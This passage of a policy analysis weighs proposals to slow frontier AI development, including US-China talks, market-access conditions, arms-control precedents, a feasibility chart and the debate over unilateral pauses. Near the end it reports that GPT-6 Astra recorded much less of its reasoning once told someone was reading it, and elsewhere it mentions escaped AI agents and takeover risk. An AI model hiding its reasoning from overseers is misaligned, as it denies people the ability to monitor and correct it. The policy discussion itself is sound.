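The warning channel is unfinished too. In mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each government could decide that its own escaped agents did not count as one.

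The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, which helps because Bessent and He meet often and can make concessions on other subjects. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks the two sides may start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a new tariff dispute could end the AI talks too. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

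Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty, as ABC News reports:

1. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. A harder one would require companies to test models before release for cyber and biological dangers, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. The hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The Shenzhen understanding is at about the first level. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri recommends that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would take them to the second level. Amodei compares the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The comparison holds only if extra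 capability, like extra missiles, adds little advantage beyond a certain point, which a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive will not believe.

### What other states could do

Countries without a leading AI company can still decide what companies may sell to their citizens. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union should open their markets only to companies that test models before release and submit to independent audits. Together these countries produce between a quarter and a third of the world's economic output, so an AI company that refused these conditions would lose a lot of customers.

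The threat is weaker if each country acts alone. In 2024 Apple and Meta held back some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Withholding products would be much more expensive for companies if six large markets had the same conditions. But a coalition that broad would be hard to assemble, because India, Brazil and South Africa have less reason than Europe to annoy Washington over a danger they did not create, and any one of them could gain investment by staying out.

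Conditions on market access also apply at the wrong stage to slow frontier development, because they don't cover models that a company uses only internally. To close this gap, the coalition would have to require audits of internal models before a company could sell anything in its markets, and American companies would probably ask Washington to retaliate.

LaForge and Orr report that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. They also want governments to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. These measures would be useful even if the United States and China never joined. Smaller countries would get their own evidence about dangerous models, and a future treaty body could take on staff who already knew how to test them.

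They want the middle powers to arrive at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 with agreed red lines for frontier development. Earlier summits give limited grounds for hope. Since Bletchley Park in 2023, these meetings have produced declarations and research institutes but no binding limits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign even the declaration.

A few countries have stronger leverage than access to their markets. Nobody could control the supply of the most advanced chipmaking machines without the Netherlands, where ASML makes them. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers agreed in a joint statement that the world needs rules for military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dutch minister also said that export controls were for his own country to decide, and he opposed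 an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. His government evidently will not restrict ASML whenever Washington asks. It might be more willing to do so under an agreement that China had also signed, because it would not be taking sides.

### Four precedents

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the most discouraging precedent. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. No country could veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it was already trying to build a bomb of its own, which it first tested in 1949. A country that is behind will distrust an agreement in which the leader gives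 up its advantage last.

The United States leads in AI by months, whereas in 1946 it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, so equal terms should be easier to find now. But a pause that froze each country's stock of chips would bring back the problem of unequal terms. China would have to accept a permanent shortage of chips, or the United States would have to let it catch up before the pause began.

Rivals can accept a great deal of intrusion when they want an agreement. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases at short notice. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and the same number of Soviet inspectors lived beside a privately owned one in Utah. The Soviet government had dismissed such inspections as spying for decades. The Americans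 had demanded the right to search almost anywhere, but they dropped the demand once the Soviets seemed ready to accept it, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites.

The INF Treaty is a good precedent for inspecting data centres and chip factories, but a weaker one for Whole-Lab Inspection. Missiles are large objects of known size, and an inspector can count them without learning how to build better ones. An inspector who reads an AI company's code could learn how to build better AI systems.

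The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Other members later negotiated inspections, but the United States rejected them in 2001, arguing that they would expose secrets without catching cheats.

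Frontier training should be easier to detect than biological weapons development, because it takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Small experiments with new training methods are harder to detect, more like biological weapons work. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, so he is evidently not against verifying treaties in general.

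The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded mainly because obeying it became cheap. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, caused by chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, rich members later helped poorer ones pay for the switch, and every country eventually joined.

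People who bought refrigerators did not care which gas was inside, but a government that wants the most capable AI for its armed forces has no substitute for it. Ordinary users are easier to satisfy because they could keep today's models and gain specialised ones for medicine or engineering. Both the hardwired pause and *AI 2040* are meant to make restraint easier to accept in this way. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are the closest model for LaForge and Orr's market conditions, though the United States was among the countries pushing for that treaty in 1987.

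### Rivalry or alarm

These facts support two very different forecasts. One is that rivalry rules out any agreement that would slow AI much. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that competition with China would continue whatever the two leaders had agreed about military AI. China's main complaint is about access to chips, which a slowdown would not give it. Even *AI 2040* put the chance of the deal it describes at no more than 15 per cent when it was published.

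On this reading, governments will keep signing promises that require them to give up little. The Shenzhen understanding fits this pattern, since neither country's generals wanted to hand over major operations to an AI anyway. A promise that required either country to give up capability would fail for the same reason the Baruch Plan did.

The other forecast is that a frightening event could make an agreement possible within months. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example. By the following June, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The two governments were still rivals, but they had become more afraid of an accident that would harm them both.

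The two-developer example helps explain how this could happen so fast. Once each developer rates the danger above 24, it prefers a mutual slowdown to racing alone, even if nothing else about the rivalry changes. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good rates the danger far below 24, but a single disaster might push his rating above it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects something like this in military AI. He told VOA that mistakes will kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He would prefer governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which he thinks nobody has yet done in enough detail.

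Disasters don't reliably produce agreements. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty, without the United States. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk led to 13 years of accusation and denial. After an AI disaster, each government might blame the other, particularly if the first sign was a cyberattack and nobody could tell whether a person had ordered it. A working channel for reporting incidents would be most valuable then, because a quick admission that an AI had escaped could stop the other country from treating the attack as deliberate.

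The event would also have to frighten both governments at about the same time. An accident in California might persuade Washington to slow down but convince Beijing that it had a chance to overtake. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed AI companies enough that they paused some training, but two months later Bessent was still saying that the United States could not pause.

The test ban also depended on negotiations that had begun in 1958, before the crisis. When the political mood changed, negotiators already knew what each side would accept. They still could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered two or three, so they left out underground tests. Governments that suddenly wanted to slow AI down would probably do the same and adopt whatever they could check with the inspectors and tools they had. They could agree to ban very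 large training runs at known data centres much sooner than they could agree to limit research.

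## Placing the proposals on a chart of ambition and feasibility

A policymaker who favours a slowdown has to choose which plans to support before anyone knows what governments will accept. It can help to plot the proposals on a chart, with ambition on the vertical axis and political feasibility on the horizontal axis. Each proposal is a point, though its scores on the two axes are hard to assign. The points that no other proposal beats on both axes make up the ambition–feasibility frontier.

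### Estimating ambition

A plan's ambition depends on how long it would delay the worldwide frontier if everyone complied, and how much that delay would reduce risk.

"Time gained" can mean a later arrival of superintelligence or a slower pace of development. *AI 2040* postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a gain of ten years. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen talks about the pace, which he wants to spread over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. By his co-author Eli Lifland's estimates, the plan would lengthen the period between automated coding and AI capable of a takeover from about one year to six, a gain of five. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most from the newest systems, those five years matter more than the years spent waiting for such systems to arrive.

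Lifland also puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 25 per cent in a full-speed race and 72 per cent under a verified deal. By his estimates, the deal removes 47 of the 75 percentage points of risk, or 63 per cent. Someone who thinks a race is only 50 per cent likely to end in catastrophe could apply the same share and estimate that the deal removes about 31 points. The conversion is crude, because someone who expects less danger may also expect safety work to go faster, but it puts different people's estimates on one scale.

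### Estimating feasibility

Feasibility also has two parts:

feasibility = chance of adoption by a deadline × chance that the parties keep the plan once adopted

*AI 2040* gives its deal a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within a decade. Multiplying the chance that the deal happens by the 52 per cent chance that it avoids both outcomes gives a feasibility of roughly 2 to 8 per cent. If an estimate of the risk removed already allows for collapse, including the 52 per cent counts the same failure twice, and the feasibility is 3 to 15 per cent.

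An agreement to slow AI development could come too late. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. In November, METR published a report on how quickly AI research is accelerating, and many people shortened their forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI research accelerating explosively in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks some people have changed their forecasts too much, and he advises preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for a fairly normal 2029.

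### The six proposals

The ranges below are judgements made for this chart, not published estimates. They assume a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe without a slowdown and a deadline at the end of 2030. "Kept" means the parties are still complying when the plan is due to end, or after ten years if it has no end date. For voluntary restraint, it means companies still hold back in 2030 if their own tests worry them.

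| Proposal | Time gained if kept | Risk removed | Chance of adoption | Chance it is kept | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary restraint** | Weeks to 3 months | 1–8 points | 80–95% | 20–50% | Companies already do it, but nobody can enforce it |
| **National limits** | 3–12 months | 5–12 points | 15–40% | 50–75% | One government can act alone, but its lead limits the delay |
| **Whole-Lab Inspection, with a rule on pace** | 1–4 years | 8–20 points | 3–12% | 45–65% | The technology exists, but a rival would see company and military secrets |
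| **Hardwired pause** | 4–10 years | 10–25 points | 1–4% | 45–65% | Cheats would need new chips, but replacing the old ones takes years |
| **AI 2040** | 5–10 years | 15–30 points | 2–10% | 40–60% | Growth gives governments a reason to join, but a collapse would be very dangerous |
| **International halt** | 10 years or more | 20–40 points | 1–4% | 30–50% | It gains the most time but needs a ban on research |

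Voluntary restraint is likely to be adopted because it has already begun, but it may not last. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and by December Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. The newer model may be safer, but shelving the older one did not delay frontier development for long.

### When one plan beats another

At the midpoints of the ranges, *AI 2040* is both more ambitious and more feasible than the hardwired pause. It removes about 23 points of risk, compared with about 18, and has a feasibility of 3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent. The other five proposals all lie on the frontier, meaning that no proposal beats any of them on both measures.

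That result is fragile because the ranges overlap. If the new chips' estimated chance of adoption were 6 per cent instead of 2.5, the hardwired pause would be back on the frontier. The chart justifies dropping a plan only when the plan's gap from the frontier is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

A plan that compares poorly on its own may still improve another. Inference-only chips would leave less spare training capacity for a race if *AI 2040* collapsed. Suppose adding them raised the chance of keeping the deal from 50 to 65 per cent but made governments slightly more reluctant, cutting the chance of adoption from 6 to 5 per cent. Feasibility would rise from 3 to about 3.3 per cent. Whole-Lab Inspection depends even more on other plans, and a national limit could give its inspectors a rule to enforce.

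Small amendments can also move a plan on the chart. Amodei would make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees but would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public (Yedidia 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). He thinks using a model for self-improvement is riskier than releasing it, so a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't use it for self-improvement. His version is more ambitious, because a company could no longer use its strongest model for research while hiding it from everyone else. Companies would probably resist it more, and Patel expects that releasing ever more advanced models may become very unpopular.

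### Why people draw different charts

How much a plan reduces risk depends on how large the risk is to begin with. At the midpoint for *AI 2040*, the plan would cut a 50 per cent risk by about 23 percentage points. The same share of a 5 per cent risk is only about 2 points, and the deaths and lost growth that come with delay may outweigh that benefit.

People also disagree about when the danger begins. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so a pause now would use up political support before it could do much good. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

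Other writers focus on different dangers. The technologist Ramez Naam considers concentration of power the greatest risk and thinks the usual safety measures make it worse. He writes in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider if he believed a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Until then, an international halt would be near the bottom of his chart. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, also worries about concentrated power, but he wants to know as well whether AI systems are conscious and how people can resist AI persuasion. He suspects that such problems need a pause of several decades, longer than the ten years in *AI 2040*.

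The LessWrong writer wolajacy would reverse the vertical axis. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It also argues that a pause could easily become permanent, because recent progress depends on enormous investment, investors are easily frightened, and after a pause only the slow improvement of chips would remain to drive progress. This is a serious objection to a long halt, but it is weaker against plans that let companies keep selling today's models, because those companies would still have income and a reason to invest when the limits ended.

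A policymaker who advises people with such different views could draw a chart for each view and look for plans that do well on several. Preparations that governments can reverse will usually do better than permanent institutions, because someone who doubts the danger gives up less by agreeing to them.

### Where effort does most good

The chart alone cannot settle where to spend money and time. A popular plan may pass without help, and a hopeless one may fail whatever anyone does. The benefit of extra effort is:

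reduction in risk = rise in the plan's chance × risk it removes

In a purely illustrative example, a treaty would remove 50 points of risk and a domestic law 15, and the benefits add up if both happen. The same budget could raise the treaty's chance of adoption from 10 to 11 per cent or the law's from 30 to 34. The treaty campaign would reduce expected risk by 1% × 50 = 0.5 points, and the campaign for the law by 4% × 15 = 0.6. Spending the budget on the law is slightly better here, but many plausible changes to the numbers would reverse that or widen the gap.

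| What changes | Gain from the treaty campaign | Gain from the law campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.50 points | 0.60 points |
| **The treaty campaign raises its chance by 2 points** | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **The law removes only 10 points of risk** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Passing the law makes a treaty 10 points likelier** | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Passing the law makes a treaty 10 points less likely** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
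| **The treaty campaign makes the law 1 point less likely** | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Effort is better spent on the modest plan if it would raise that plan's chance by more than 3.3 times as much as it would raise the ambitious plan's, because the ambitious plan's benefit is 3.3 times as large (50/15). Lifland's estimates give a lower threshold. Compared with a full-speed race, his verified deal removes 47 points of risk and domestic regulation removes 20, so the chance of regulation would have to rise about 2.4 times as much as the chance of a deal. If the country would have regulated its companies even without a deal, the deal removes only 27 more points, and the threshold falls to about 1.4.

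Nobody knows how much a given budget would change either chance, so these calculations are more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them. They also ignore diminishing returns. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects AI employees who become rich when their companies go public to spend heavily on politics, and warns that Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups, with similar tactics. Concentrating the money on those few groups could provoke a backlash, so he recommends funding a broad portfolio.

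Some of the money could go to alignment research instead of a slowdown. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated that choice in private, revising their statements in response to each other. They did not find the choice obvious, and they persuaded each other on many points. Alignment research and a slowdown are worth more together, since a delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time.

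### How feasibility changes

Alarming events can change how feasible every proposal on the chart is. At The Curve, an October 2026 conference attended by people from AI companies and Washington, Mowshowitz found that company staff were frightened and thought that the public and Washington were "waking up fast" (*The Curve Bends You*). He attributed this to the Hugging Face attack, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and the events around them. But the officials who attend such a conference aren't typical, and the administration's position hadn't changed. Alarm can also make an agreement less likely at first, because an official who sees AI's military value but not the danger of losing control will want to race.

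Better verification tools improve both parts of feasibility, because governments are more willing to sign an agreement they can check and less tempted to break it. If new tools raised the chance of adopting *AI 2040* from 6 to 8 per cent and the chance of keeping it once adopted from 50 to 65 per cent, feasibility would rise from 3 to 5.2 per cent.

People also have to accept the tools a plan uses. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares chip controls with American controls on factories that make the sedative Xanax. Chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies, so he expects that controlling them would be easier and that most people would hardly notice. The comparison works well for factories but less well for the research restrictions that some plans would add.

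If the American lead over China shrank from seven months to three, the United States could develop at half speed for only six months, instead of 14, before China drew level, so national limits would become less ambitious. A mutual agreement might be easier to reach, because neither country would give up much of an advantage, but in Gan's example a pause stops being worth keeping sooner when the rivals are equal.

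Because feasibility can rise suddenly, a plan that is out of reach today may still be worth preparing. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis that frightens both governments. In that crisis, an agreement that removes 25 points of risk has a 5 per cent chance of being adopted if nobody has prepared it, and a 25 per cent chance if the drafts, inspectors and equipment are ready. Preparation then reduces risk by 20% × (25% − 5%) × 25 = 1 point, even if the agreement has no chance in calmer times.

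MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists definitions, checks and responses to violations among the requirements for an enforceable pause. Officials could settle much of this years before a crisis. If they waited for one, the political mood might change back before the equipment for the checks arrived.

### Stepping stones or substitutes

Advocates disagree about whether modest measures lead to ambitious ones. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The podcaster Liron Shapira welcomed the ban as a precedent in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, although he said the government had acted "like a clown show", with bad motives and no thought for China or a treaty. He argued that nobody could now say that a government would never stop an AI model. His interviewer Prakash Narayanan replied that improvised, selective rules also teach technology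 companies to mistrust the government. A bad precedent could therefore make the next measure harder to pass.

A modest law can also take the place of a stronger one. Leicht describes a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, that would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Congress might later build on the federal rules, but if it did not, states would have lost some of their power to pass stricter ones. The terms of a compromise therefore matter more than its size, because a modest step is more likely to lead to a stronger agreement if it creates inspectors, data or legal powers that the later agreement could use, and if it leaves stricter rules possible.

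Gabriel Alfour, whose group ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence, thinks advocates should ask directly for what they want. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026), he reports that his group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Others had advised the group to focus on current issues. These are the group's own figures, and backing a campaign is much easier than voting for a law that slows down companies. Still, they suggest that lawmakers will not necessarily dismiss an ambitious request.

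### Against SURA

The sharpest disagreement about strategy is over what to do if a global pause never comes. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against a position it calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander describes its supporters as believing that companies worried about alignment must stop even if others keep racing, that these companies' worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if they do so alone.

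Alexander wants a global pause, ideally for decades. His fallback is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead, pause together when superintelligence is close, and use their joint lead to work on alignment. They would release their system at the last moment before a less careful company overtook them. He calls this dangerous but can think of nothing much better if the race can't be stopped. If the careful companies leave the race now, they will have no joint lead. He thinks advocates of leaving are giving up this fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or for none.

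The increase needed to justify stopping depends on how well the fallback works. Suppose a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it happened, would have a 90 per cent chance of leading to a good outcome.

| Assumption | Success of the fallback if the careful company stays | If it stops | Chance of a global pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The fallback usually works** | 60% | 50% | 32.5% |
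| **The fallback usually fails** | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| **The fallback usually works, and the company stops only briefly** | 60% | 57% | 18% |

In the first row, staying gives a good outcome 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 60 = 63 per cent of the time. Stopping matches this only if it raises the chance of a global pause to 32.5 per cent, which is a lot to expect from one company. In the second row, raising that chance by six points is enough. These numbers are invented, but real people disagree by about as much. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reproduces an exchange in which Alexander gave a really good version of the fallback at least a 90 per cent chance of working and put his overall risk of doom at 25 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of six to 12 months.

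Mowshowitz agrees that a pause probably won't happen and that many good outcomes would then depend on the fallback, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the world as a whole should pursue both the pause and the fallback, even if not every person or group does. Someone who resigns with a public warning may help both plans by raising awareness and making companies more careful. Coxon's resignation fits that claim, although it came so soon after the Hugging Face attack that nobody can separate their effects.

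The fallback also needs tests that can show whether a system is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra began writing down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment, but not in three months. Both are reasons to put the fallback well below 90 per cent.

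Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving prefers, a company announces that it has stopped capability research, defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves staff to alignment and products. It resumes the research if others don't follow. A company with a three-month lead would lose only a third of it in a one-month trial, which is why the third row of the table needs a much smaller rise than the first. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that rivals join, because they would have to judge ambiguous evidence about rivals' intentions, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

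Decker takes Alexander's side. He argues that safety measures are expensive, so a company can afford them only while it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders stopped, others would catch up and take bigger risks. That may well happen after a long pause by one company, but it is less likely after a short trial.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback on moral grounds. He has long admired Alexander for defending rules that would still work well if everyone followed them. He thinks the fallback fails that test, because any company can decide that it is the responsible one and race to stay ahead. In practice, he says, the fallback amounts to an openly nationalist race. He prefers plans that a large coalition could accept, though he claims only medium confidence in his argument.

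Alexander answered that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and still finds his position deeply distasteful. Alexander also accepted that these companies might fail to agree on a pause, which is a large concession because they would have to stop when they had the most to lose by doing so. A written agreement now, with a shared auditor and a clear trigger, would make a company pause more credible. It would also give governments something to extend if they later wanted a wider pause.

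### Testing a plan as a story

Writing a year-by-year account of how a plan would succeed can improve the estimates on the chart. The AI Futures Project calls this scenario scrutiny and believes that most AI policy proposals fail it. The writer has to decide who acts, in what order, and how rivals respond, and may discover that success depends on something unlikely or has unpleasant side effects. Armed forces and pandemic planners already use similar exercises.

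The group thinks such tests are rare in AI policy because testing a favourite plan may expose its faults, while testing an opponent's plan takes a lot of work for little reward. Some readers complained that *AI 2040* mixes forecasts with hopes and depends on unlikely events. Mowshowitz replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that people who think the plan can't happen should work on an alternative.

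The complaint that scenarios rely on unlikely events matters when someone uses a scenario to estimate a probability. The probabilities of the steps multiply, as with the six steps of a US national project, so a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step sounds convincing. A policymaker can use the scenario to list the steps, estimate the probability of each, and see which ones preparation would improve most. Several people should write versions, because one author may overlook the same problem throughout.

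Larsen wants other researchers to write detailed scenarios for competing plans, since none of them has had as much public testing as his own. His list includes arms control for AI chips and a "CERN for AI", a single international project that would stay well ahead of all others. He also asks for scenarios of plans that are less desirable than *AI 2040* but may be easier to implement. Governments are more likely to adopt these, so finding their faults early could be especially useful. Anyone writing a scenario for a national waiting period, for example, would have to decide what the US government does when a Chinese company catches up.
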